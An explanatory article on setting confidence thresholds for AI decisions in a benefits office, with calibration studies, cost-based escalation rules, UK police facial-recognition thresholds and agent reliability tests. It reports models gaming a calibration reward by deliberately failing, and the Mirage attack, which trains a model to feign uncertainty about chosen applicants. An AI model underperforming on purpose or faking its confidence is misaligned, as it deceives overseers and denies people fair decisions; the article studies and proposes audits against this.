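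They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that each need facts from two paragraphs, and removed none, one or both of those paragraphs so that the training data resembled the office's incomplete files. They compared the model's confidence with other sources of confidence, all applied to a model rewarded only for right answers.

| Source of the score | AUROC, same task | ECE, same task | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
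|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Simple checker that reads the model's internal state | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second language model trained as a checker | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence, calibration reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model was right 63 percent of the time on the main task, and its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 implies that its confidence score was nearly 100 percent almost every time. Adding the calibration reward removed nearly all of the gap between confidence and accuracy, and left accuracy at 62 percent. On other tasks, the gap still averaged 21 points, which is too large for an office to use the scores without adjustment.

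The table makes the new reward look better than it should. On the main task, the probability of the answer's words ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than any other method, and a simple correction could have fixed much of its poor calibration. The new reward's advantage on other tasks, 0.68 against 0.60, is stronger evidence for it. Damani and colleagues also conclude that ordinary reward training harms calibration, but their figures support this only on the other tasks, where the untrained model's ECE was 0.40. On the main task, ordinary training lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, presumably because accuracy rose by 23 points while the model's stated confidence stayed near certainty.

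A model rewarded only for calibration can earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models this way in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* and got almost no right answers. A reward that also counts correctness can still favor wrong answers if the calibration penalty is doubled. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected reward is then p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so a model with a 40 percent chance of being right does better by failing on purpose. When they tested the doubled penalty on questions with paragraphs removed, accuracy fell from 63 to 53 percent on the easy questions and from 21 to 10 percent on the hard ones.

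Some of those models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which Tan and colleagues count as gaming the reward. But "Unknown" is a good answer when a question's supporting paragraphs are missing, and a benefits office would prefer it to a guess. Tan and colleagues leave open how a reward should treat such cases.

Tan et al. also prove that the error penalty from Kalai et al. and the reward from Damani et al. belong to one family. Suppose an examiner draws the threshold t at random after the model has stated its confidence c, choosing low values more often than high ones (with a density of 2(1 − t)), and counts the answer only if c is at least t. On average, a right answer then earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one loses c², which are the amounts in Damani's formula. Training a model with that formula therefore in effect trains it for every threshold at once.

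A more recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and uses both in training. Damani's and Tan's experiments used models with at most about seven billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. They therefore don't show how much the same rewards would improve the models an office is likely to buy.

### Correcting scores after training

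An office that buys a model can't retrain it, but it can recalibrate the scores. The simplest way is to replace each score with the model's accuracy on held-out cases that scored about the same. In the table of 100 claims, scores around 0.95 become 0.85 and scores around 0.60 become 0.80.

The corrected scores are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.80, so claims that looked very different carry almost the same risk. The original scores had an AUROC of only 0.54, and recalibration revealed this weakness but did not fix it. Other methods stretch or compress all the scores by one formula, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

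Held-out cases also have to resemble the cases the system will decide, and Filcik stresses calibrating on real, representative documents. If the office uses only complete files to correct its scores, a file with an estimated income will be scored as if it were complete. The office could avoid this by correcting scores separately for files with and without a payslip, provided it has enough old cases of each kind.

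### When a higher threshold makes things worse

Under Doku's condition, no band of scores may be more accurate than the cases above it, because raising the threshold to remove such a band would lower accuracy. Accuracy at the lower threshold is a weighted average of the band that would be removed and the cases that would remain.

A confidence score that tracks being right isn't enough to make automation worthwhile. Doku tested a program that assigned 10,000 hospital patients to types of care, and its accuracy rose steadily across five confidence bands, from 23 percent in the lowest to 94 percent in the highest. A threshold of 0.8 gave 93 percent accuracy, but only 3 percent of patients scored that high.

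Sometimes a violation occurs only because the score was badly built. In data on visitors who had clicked on advertisements, a score with hand-picked weights put more eventual buyers in its lowest band (9.3 percent) than in its middle one (6.9 percent). Fitting the weights to past data removed the problem.

Doku used 100,000 film ratings to test a confidence score that counted how many earlier ratings the system had from the user. For users with none, the score was the number of ratings for the film. Leaving out the lowest-scoring quarter of predictions cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points, and the error shrank at every step up to that point. Counts worked here because the main problem was a lack of data, but problems caused by changes in the world are harder to fix.

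They failed when the program learned from early ratings and predicted later ones. Leaving out the lowest-scoring tenth of predictions reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but leaving out a quarter raised it to 1.035. The error rose as often as it did when Doku removed predictions at random. A user with hundreds of old ratings has a high count even if their taste has since changed. The differences are small and come from one set of ratings, but the same problem can occur elsewhere. If a new law lowered the income limit for an allowance, a score that counted similar past claims would stay highest for the most common claims, even though all those past claims were decided under the old limit.

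Disagreement among five models tracked error much better on the later ratings. Leaving out the 25% of ratings on which the models disagreed most cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001, with one tiny rise along the way. Measuring disagreement wouldn't help with the new law, because all five models would have learned the old limit and would agree on the wrong decision.

Doku is also sceptical of checkers trained to spot unusually large errors. One had an AUROC of about 0.71 on its training data and 0.61 to 0.62 on new data, which he attributes to the change in conditions. Some of that drop may be overfitting, since almost any program does better on the examples it learned from. In the same study, another score trained to predict errors reduced the error on later ratings from 1.027 to 1.016, with a single reversal. The evidence against trained checkers is therefore weaker than the evidence against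 counts.

### Stated confidence and accuracy in recent models

Some models state their confidence about as well as a person does. ConfidenceBench gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that only someone who had been there could answer, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25 percent confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367.

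ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. That is a thin basis for separating the two qualities, because its Brier score matched the winner's to three decimals, and the Brier score partly measures accuracy anyway. Chatrath and colleagues have better evidence in *READY or Not*, where the agents' accuracy was unrelated to how well their confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones.

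Confidence scores can be meaningless on an unusual task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing a writer's age. For five of them, stated confidence either didn't help predict whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between models, so a high score mainly reflected which model had produced it. A threshold of 0.90 set for one model could therefore let through a very different share of cases when applied to another.

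The gap between stated confidence and accuracy can be large on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average stated chance was 62 percent, but it settled about 10 percent. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51. Part of this gap comes from the selection, because a model that picks the problems it rates most promising will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated. A system that acts only on scores above a threshold selects cases in the same way, so its scores on those cases can also be too high.

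Sánchez's test with financial documents is closer to office work. Each model answered first with only the relevant documents, then with the full folder, which also contained irrelevant files. The table shows the full-folder results, excluding a few answers that came without a number.

| Stated confidence | Claude Fable 5: answers | Right | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.60 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
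| 0.60 to 0.79 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 26 | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 81 | 72 | 118 | 96 |

A threshold of 0.90 would have stopped 14 of Fable 5's 23 errors and required review of 37 answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have stopped only 4 of 26 errors, because the model gave nearly every answer a score above 0.90. Fable 5's results also contain a small inversion of the kind Doku describes. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 would have lowered accuracy from 84 to 83 percent, because the five answers it removed were all correct. Five answers are far too few to conclude that answers in this band are really more accurate than those with higher scores.

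These figures probably overstate the overconfidence, because the grader marked some correct answers wrong, such as one that abbreviated "million" to "M". Across all six models, 72 percent of the wrong answers had a confidence of 0.80 or more, and the provisional correction reduced that share to about half.

The extra files hurt Fable 5's calibration more than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which was poor from the start. Calculated from Sánchez's confidence bands, Fable 5's ECE is about 0.05 with only the relevant documents and 0.10 with the full folder, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rises from 0.16 to 0.19. Fable 5's average confidence in its top band fell only from 94.5 to 93.5 percent, but its error rate there roughly doubled, from 5 to 11 percent. An office that tested Fable 5 on only the relevant documents and then connected it to the whole archive would see almost the same confidence scores but get about twice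 as many errors above its threshold.

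## Set the threshold from the costs of errors and review

With a reliable confidence score, the benefits office can predict how often its system will be wrong. How many errors it should accept to save reviewers' time depends on the cost of an error and the cost of a review.

### Chow's rule and the ten claims

Suppose a wrong decision costs €200, a review costs €10, and reviewers never make mistakes. If the system acts on a claim with confidence c, its chance of being wrong is 1 − c, so acting costs 200(1 − c) on average. Acting is at least as cheap as a review when

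200(1 − c) ≤ 10, which means 1 − c ≤ 0.05, or c ≥ 0.95.

For any error cost E and review cost R, the threshold is 1 − R/E. Engineers call this Chow's rule, after Chow's 1970 paper on rejecting doubtful characters. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a €2,000 error and a €100 review also give 0.95. If the scores are calibrated, the rule picks the option with the lower expected cost for each claim, so no other way of dividing the claims can have a lower expected total cost.

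The ten old claims used earlier show how the costs add up.

| Threshold | Claims reviewed | Expected cost if scores are calibrated | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | €416 | €600 |
| 0.70 | 3 | €198 | €230 |
| 0.80 | 5 | €124 | €50 |
| 0.90 | 6 | €104 | €60 |
| 0.95 | 8 | €92 | €80 |
| review everything | 10 | €100 | €100 |

A threshold of 0.80 was cheapest on these ten claims because claims C, D and E all happened to be right. If the office acted on 100 claims like claim E, which scored 0.85, it would expect 15 errors costing €3,000 in total and would save only €1,000 in reviews.

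The rule fails if the scores are wrong. In the earlier table of 100 claims, those scored around 0.95 were right only 85 percent of the time, so acting on one costs €30 on average, three times the price of a review. With corrected scores, no band of claims is above 0.85, so the rule sends all 100 to a person.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong in 2 percent of cases, escalating a claim costs €10 plus 0.02 × €200, or €14, and the threshold falls to 1 − 14/200, or 0.93. If they are wrong in 10 percent, it falls to 0.85. (A single error rate is a simplification, since reviewers may do worse on the hard claims they are sent.)

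### When one error is worse than the other

A family may lose its home if the office wrongly refuses its claim, while a wrong payment costs the office some money. Suppose a wrong refusal costs €1,000, a wrong payment costs €200, and faultless review still costs €10. The system now needs the probability p that the claimant is eligible.

| Chance of eligibility | Cost of paying | Cost of refusing | Cost of review | Cheapest |
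|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | €6 | €970 | €10 | pay |
| 0.90 | €20 | €900 | €10 | review |
| 0.50 | €100 | €500 | €10 | review |
| 0.03 | €194 | €30 | €10 | review |
| 0.005 | €199 | €5 | €10 | refuse |

Paying is worthwhile when 200(1 − p) ≤ 10, which means p is at least 0.95. Refusing is worthwhile when 1,000p ≤ 10, which means p is at most 0.01. Cases in between go to review.

The system therefore needs 95 percent confidence to pay and 99 percent to refuse. With a single threshold of 95 percent for both decisions, it would refuse the claimant in the fourth row. Among 1,000 such claimants, it would wrongly refuse 30, which would cost €30,000 and save €10,000 in reviews.

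An office with no reviewers should pay a claim whenever 200(1 − p) is less than 1,000p, or when p is above one in six. It would pay many claims that are probably invalid, because denying a valid claim costs five times as much as paying an invalid one.

Reviewers' errors lower the threshold for paying much more than they raise the threshold for refusing. If reviewers get 2 percent of claims wrong in either direction, the threshold for paying drops from 0.95 to 0.86, and the one for refusing rises from 0.01 to 0.014. Most claimants near the threshold for paying are eligible, so a reviewer's mistake there is usually a wrong refusal, which costs more than a wrong payment.

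### Test, treat or do neither

Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer considered a doctor who can leave a patient untreated, treat at once, or order a test and follow its result. They derived two thresholds for the probability p that the patient has the disease. Let B be the benefit of treating a sick patient, H the harm of treating a healthy one, and T the cost or risk of the test. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative.

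Testing becomes better than doing nothing at

p = [(1 − specificity) × H + T] / [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

and treating at once becomes better than testing at

p = [specificity × H − T] / [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B].

In one example, a treatment has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 2, and a test has a burden of 0.1 and is right for 90 percent of both the sick and the healthy. The thresholds are then disease probabilities of 0.3/9.2, or about 3 percent, and 1.7/2.8, or about 61 percent. The doctor leaves patients below the lower threshold alone, tests those between the two, and treats those above the upper one without a test. Testing patients above the upper threshold would do more harm than good, because a tenth of the sick ones would test negative and go untreated.

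In the benefits office, a reviewer takes the place of the test. If B is €1,000, H is €200, T is €10 and reviewers are right 98 percent of the time, the two formulas give thresholds of 0.014 and 0.86, the same as before. Chow's rule covers the simpler case where both errors cost the same.

The middle range can also disappear. In the medical example, if the test cost more than about 1.33, the doctor should never order it and should treat only patients whose probability of disease is above one in six. Likewise, a slow, unreliable review can be worse than deciding either way without it, so passing a claim to a person is not always the careful option.

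### What a default threshold assumes

Software often comes with a default threshold of 0.5 or 0.8, which implies a cost per error that an office keeping the default never chose. Solving Chow's rule for the cost of an error gives that figure. If a review costs €10 and is always correct, the implied costs are as follows:

| Threshold | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | €20 |
| 0.80 | €50 |
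| 0.95 | €200 |
| 0.99 | €1,000 |
| 0.999 | €10,000 |

With only two possible decisions, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 escalates nothing. A threshold of 0.8 is right if an error is five times as bad as a review. That may be true for sorting incoming letters into folders, but 0.8 is far too low for stopping a family's housing allowance.

A system that makes both kinds of decision needs a threshold for each. An agent in a benefits office might file letters, suspend payments and delete old records. If all three actions require 0.95 confidence, reviewers will spend much of their day on letter filing, and the agent will still wrongly delete records that nobody can restore.

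An error costs less when it is easier to undo. Suppose the office notices 90 percent of its wrong payments and recovers them at a cost of €20 each, while the rest cost the full €200. The average error then costs €38, and the threshold falls to about 0.74. But the office has to measure how often such corrections actually happen. Australia's welfare agency could have cancelled any of its averaged debts, but it left recipients to find the mistake and prove it.

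Making an action reversible is often easier than increasing the system's confidence. If the agent archives old records for 90 days before deleting them, staff have that time to notice a wrong choice before it does much harm.

### Costs that resist a price

The €10 for a review covers an officer's time but not the claimant's costs, and she may wait three weeks and borrow money for the rent. If that wait costs her €40, a review costs €50 in total, and with errors at €200 the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.75. The office would escalate too many cases if it left out her costs, and too few if it left out the distress of a wrong refusal.

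Nobody can price that distress exactly, but the office can try a range. If a wrong refusal costs €500, the system should refuse only when the chance of eligibility is at most 0.02. If it costs €5,000, that limit drops to 0.002. The office can then count the claims that fall between the two limits. If there are 40 a year, it can review them all for €400 without settling on a price. If there are 4,000, the choice of price matters a great deal, and the people responsible for the allowance should make it rather than the engineers who built the system.

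Some limits should not be part of the calculation. The office might decide never to claim back money without evidence of what the person earned in each period, and never to refuse anyone solely because a document is missing. An ordinary program can apply these rules before it checks the confidence score. Raising the threshold to 1.00 would not replace these rules, because a system can be wrong at full confidence, as the CliniCARE-Bench tests on hospital records showed.

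Critics of this method object that it gives value judgements a false precision. Someone guesses that a wrong refusal costs €1,000, and the calculation turns that guess into a threshold of 0.99, which looks like a measurement. The usual reply is that every threshold contains such a judgement. An office that picks 0.8 because it feels safe has decided, without realising it, that an error costs as much as five reviews. Writing the figure down allows a tenants' group, for example, to argue that it is too low.

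That is a good reply to anyone who would rather choose a threshold by instinct. It is a weaker reply to the related worry that adding up costs hides who bears them. A threshold can have the lowest total cost even if most of its errors affect a small group of people who had no part in setting it.

### The British police and the higher threshold

British police forces search for unknown suspects by using software to compare a picture, perhaps from CCTV or a phone, with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. The software scores each photograph for how closely it resembles the picture and returns those that score above a threshold. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer.

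Unlike in the benefits office, a person reviews only the cases above this threshold. Raising it protects people who merely look like the suspect, but it can also exclude the suspect from review.

The score also measures likeness, not the probability that a match is correct. The parliamentary research office POST notes that some live police cameras use a threshold of 0.6, and that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts (99.5 percent) from the Metropolitan Police's cameras in 2024–25 were correct. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows that the software behind the custody searches gives very different results at similar thresholds. The laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable.

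It tested the software with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photographs. The database included the volunteer's own photograph in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where anyone the software returned was the wrong person.

| Threshold | Right person found | Stranger returned, all searches | Stranger returned, white women | Stranger returned, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
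| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate was 0.4 percent for Black men, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people. The 0.80 row matches press reports that errors were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. That ratio is unreliable, because 0.1 percent of the white women's searches is at most a handful of errors. At 0.70 the ratio is about five, but the gap between the two groups is 57 percentage points instead of 10. A lower threshold therefore makes the bias look smaller as a ratio but exposes far more Black women to false matches.

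The Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, according to a written answer from the policing minister, Jones (2026), in *Police*. Documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, show that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold that would reduce it significantly. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. In its documents, the council accepted that the higher setting had reduced the bias, but said that it had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

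Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable responsible for the database, defended the reversal in a statement carried by DESIblitz. She said the council had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public from people who could cause harm. She was confident that training and guidance protected people from the bias.

The fall from 56 to 14 percent is weaker evidence for that defence than it seems, because it counts all leads, not just correct ones. In the laboratory's test, which used volunteers whose faces were in focus, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7 percent of the correct matches. If police pictures were that good, most of the lost leads would have pointed to the wrong people. But police pictures are often worse, and a true match from a blurred CCTV frame may score low, so the higher threshold could also have hidden many real suspects. The police could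 have checked by rerunning old searches in which they later confirmed the suspect's identity and counting how many correct matches disappeared.

They might also have tried a setting in between. In the test, a threshold of 0.85 still found 97.4 percent of the right people and returned a stranger in 1.2 percent of Black women's searches instead of 9.9 percent. The real figures would differ because the police database is about a hundred times larger and so likely to contain many more lookalikes.

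Raising the threshold also affects racial groups unequally. At 0.90, the software found 98 percent of Asian people who were in the database, 91 percent of white people and 87 percent of Black people. Crimes by suspects from some groups would therefore go unsolved more often, though a search that misses an innocent person does them no harm.

The laboratory also found that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the software's bias. It recalculated its results at 0.70 as if the search pictures had matched the mix of people arrested in England and Wales. White men, about 69 percent of those arrested, then made up 29 percent of the strangers ranked first. Black women, about 1 percent of those arrested, made up 9 percent, still far more than their share of the searches would explain.

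Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says the tests found the right person in over 99 percent of searches at the police setting. That suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, because the figure at 0.85 was 97.4 percent.

The Home Office says that the bias appears in "a limited set of circumstances" and that human checks contain it. Officers must treat a match as intelligence rather than evidence, compare the faces themselves and look for other evidence before they act. The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that this algorithm has settings with high accuracy and no significant difference between groups. It adds that the police can later consider changing the settings "as a matter of operational policy", so the same forces could repeat their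 2024 decision with the new algorithm.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias despite regular contact. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee the police, thought it clear that forces had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

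The argument for the lower threshold depends on officers catching the software's mistakes. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Two months later, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a burglary in a city he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the software had wrongly matched him with another man of south Asian heritage, and that police held him for nearly 10 hours.

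In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that the checks were not reliable. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on matches and acted inappropriately, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's coverage. The inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 percent of which returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells such software. If the 74 percent is comparable with the earlier 56 percent, officers now have more candidates to check than before the bias came to light.

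A week before the inspectorate reported, the government promised to require independent tests of bias and to set up a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says forces can start using the replacement algorithm next year.

The higher threshold caused problems for the police forces that asked for the old one, and they noticed within weeks. Harm from the lower threshold falls on people in the database, who may never learn that software put them on a list. Weighing the two fairly would have required an estimate of how many of those people officers later questioned or arrested, but in late 2025 nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match.

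### Groups that wait longer and gain less

Even a system that escalates every doubtful case can treat groups unequally. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues used five image and text datasets to test classifiers that abstain when unsure. Abstaining more raised average accuracy, but it often widened the accuracy gap between groups and even lowered accuracy for some of them.

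This happens when a model has learned a shortcut that fails for a minority. Suppose the benefits system has learned that irregular deposits mean undeclared income. That is often true of people with salaries, but casual workers' normal pay is irregular. The office tests the system on 1,000 old claims with a threshold of 0.95.

| | 900 salaried claimants | 100 casual workers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
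| Right if the system decides everything | 810, or 90% | 45, or 45% | 85.5% |
| Decided at the threshold | 600, or 67% | 20, or 20% | 62% |
| Right among those decided | 594, or 99% | 8, or 40% | 97.1% |

Four in five casual workers wait for a reviewer, compared with one in three salaried claimants, even though the overall result looks excellent. The casual workers who do get an automatic decision are worse off than with no threshold, because the system's confidence in its decisions about casual workers is highest when the misleading sign is strongest.

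Jones, Sagawa and their co-authors prove that abstaining improves accuracy for a group if the model is right about that group more than half the time, and worsens it if the model is right less than half the time. The proof assumes that the group's scores are spread symmetrically and meet a further condition on their shape. A higher threshold therefore cannot improve accuracy for the casual workers. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstaining helped all the groups.

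The office should therefore compare coverage, errors and waiting times for each group before it sets a threshold. A separate threshold for casual workers could stop the wrong automatic decisions, but it would send even more casual workers to the queue. Fixing the model or assigning more reviewers to that queue would deal with both problems. Where the groups differ by ethnicity or sex, separate thresholds may also be unlawful.

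### Pretending to be unsure

*Confidential Guardian* (2025), by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues, shows how a dishonest lender or public office could turn certain people away by making its system look uncertain about them. Their attack, called Mirage, trains a model to give low confidence to a chosen kind of applicant while still picking the right answer. For a yes-or-no decision, the model might assign 0.55 to the right answer and 0.45 to the wrong one. An ordinary accuracy test would not detect this, but any threshold above 0.55 would leave all those applicants without a decision.

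The attack can be detected from the calibration of the scores. If answers scored at 0.55 are right 95 percent of the time, the scores are far too low. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor check for such gaps on a set of reference cases. The institution could still give the auditor false scores, so their proposal also includes a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the institution prove the scores came from its real model without revealing how the model works.

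The check can succeed only if the reference cases include people like those targeted. An auditor whose sample has no casual workers, for example, would not detect that the model's confidence had been deliberately lowered for them. Honest training can also produce an underconfident model, so underconfidence alone does not prove bad intent. Rabanser and colleagues demonstrated the attack in experiments and did not accuse any real institution of using it.

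An office could also abuse abstention more easily, without changing the model. It could set a very high threshold for one district, or let that district's review queue grow until claimants give up. The scores would be unaltered, so a calibration check would not detect this. Auditors would need a log of every threshold change and of how long each escalated claim waited. Requiring the office to start provisional payments when a review takes longer than, say, three weeks would help more directly, because the office would no longer save money by leaving a claim undecided.

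## Test the threshold before use and keep checking it

A threshold calculated from costs works only if the confidence scores are accurate, so the benefits office should test the threshold on held-out cases before the system decides claims alone.

The office divides its old claims at random into two sets. It tries different thresholds on the first set and picks one. It then freezes the threshold, the model, the model's instructions and the rules for missing documents, and runs the system once on the second set. If the system fails, the office can choose a new threshold, but it needs new held-out claims to test it.

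The second set is necessary because choosing the threshold with the best result favors thresholds that got lucky. Suppose ten thresholds all have a true error rate of 5 percent, and the office tries each on 100 unreviewed decisions. Each has a 12 percent chance of showing two errors or fewer. If the ten trials were independent, at least one threshold would show two errors or fewer 72 percent of the time, and the office would choose it and expect an error rate of 2 percent or less. In practice the thresholds share most of their claims, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

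### How many cases a test needs

Results on the second set can also be good by chance, so the office should compare its target with a confidence bound instead of the observed average. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 right decisions in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9 percent, and it would be smaller at any higher error rate. If 300 unreviewed decisions are all right, the office can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent, which puts the lower confidence bound on accuracy at about 99 percent. By the same calculation, the four right decisions at the 0.90 threshold in the table of ten claims support only an error rate below 53 percent.

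A larger test can tolerate a few errors.

| Errors found | Unreviewed decisions needed to support an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

Small tests also reject many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 decisions without an error. It has a 57 percent chance of passing the 1,049-decision test.

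These numbers include only decisions above the threshold. If the system decides 62 percent of all claims, the office needs about 480 old claims to get 300 unreviewed decisions. If it decides only 20 percent of casual workers' claims, the office needs 1,500 of their old claims for the same assurance about that group.

Related cases add less information than unrelated ones. Chatrath and colleagues do not count several runs of the same case as new cases, and they treat cases from the same patient as a cluster. Likewise, the office learns less from 300 claims by employees of one company than from 300 claims by employees of different companies, because the claims from one company may all depend on the same payroll software.

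### Sixteen agents and their assumed reviewers

READY, which Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI published in September 2026, applies this procedure to an agent and its reviewers together. The team took the 750 hospital audits of CliniCARE-Bench and split them at random, using 375 to choose each agent's threshold and 375 to test it. The quantity under test was the reliability of the whole arrangement:

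reliability = coverage × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewer accuracy

The target was 0.76, and the team assumed reviewers are right 90 percent of the time. The published percentages imply the following counts for the two agents that were almost equally accurate working alone.

| | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without review | 264 (70.4%) | 228 (60.8%) |
| Right among those accepted | 221 (83.7%) | 178 (78.1%) |
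| Sent to a reviewer | 111 (29.6%) | 147 (39.2%) |
| Assumed right among those reviewed | 99.9 (90%) | 132.3 (90%) |
| Reliability | 320.9 of 375, or 0.856 | 310.3 of 375, or 0.827 |
| Lower confidence bound | 0.826 | 0.797 |

To get the last row, the team calculated a 95 percent lower bound for accuracy on the accepted cases and put it into the formula. For Sonnet 5, that bound is about 79.5 percent, which gives 0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.826. An agent qualifies if the result reaches the target, so both agents qualified.

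Sonnet 5 accepted 36 more cases than GPT-5.4 but made seven fewer errors on accepted cases, because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. It also did better at other targets. At 0.80, Sonnet 5 needed review for 41.6 percent of cases, compared with 59.2 percent for GPT-5.4. At 0.71, Sonnet 5 met the target with 12.0 percent of cases reviewed, while GPT-5.4 missed the target with 12.5 percent reviewed.

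The gap narrows under a stricter definition of success. When the team counted a verdict as right only if the investigation behind it had no disqualifying fault, the review shares at the 0.76 target rose to 41.6 and 46.9 percent. The paper calls both agents "undeployable" under this definition, but its results table shows that both qualify.

GLM-5.2 was the only agent that failed at the 0.76 target, although it had tied for the highest accuracy on the first half of the cases. With its threshold, it reached at least 0.81 on the first half but only 0.762 on the second, with a lower bound of 0.725. Even perfect reviewers would have raised that lower bound only to about 0.74, because the threshold sent them just 41 of the 375 cases (10.9 percent).

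Chatrath and colleagues add that GLM-5.2 would have qualified with a stricter threshold and 32.0 percent of cases reviewed. But they learned this from the held-out half, so by their own rule they would have to test that threshold on new cases before accepting it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different confidence values across all 750 cases, which left few possible thresholds. Only a threshold that sent every case to a person reached 0.81 on the first half. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore qualified with a reliability of 0.90, but that figure is just the accuracy the team assumed for reviewers.

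A less strict threshold would have met the 0.76 target. The one used for Gemini 3.1 Pro at the 0.71 target sent 33.6 percent of cases to review and gave a reliability of 0.838 on the held-out half, with a lower bound of 0.808. But the team could not switch to it after seeing this result without losing the protection against choosing a threshold that passed by luck. A system with finer confidence scores would have had more thresholds to choose from.

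### The safety margin

The team required each threshold to reach 0.81 on the first half, which left a safety margin of 0.05 above the target of 0.76 on held-out cases. Without a margin, a threshold that just reaches 0.76 on the first half will score lower on the second about as often as higher. Even if it scores exactly 0.76 again, it fails, because the lower bound is about three points below the observed figure.

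The team repeated the exercise for all 496 combinations of 31 targets and 16 agents. Only 46 percent qualified without the margin, compared with 95 percent with it. The 95 percent figure overstates how well the method works, because it includes agents like Gemini 3.1 Pro that passed by sending everything to reviewers. The margin also led Sonnet 5 to exceed a reliability target of 0.76 by almost ten points, partly through reviews the target did not require.

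An office that tests several systems and buys the best one has to allow for luck again. If 16 systems all fell just short of the target, each would still have up to a 5 percent chance of passing. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one system passed would be up to 56 percent. Chatrath and colleagues say that their claims apply to each agent and target separately, so the claims do not cover an agent chosen because it did best in their table. The buyer should test that agent again on new cases.

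### What the 90 percent leaves unproven

No clinician reviewed the cases that the agents escalated, so the 90 percent accuracy for reviewers is an assumption. It also caps the combined accuracy of agents and reviewers at 90 percent, because the agents' accuracy on accepted cases stayed below that at every threshold.

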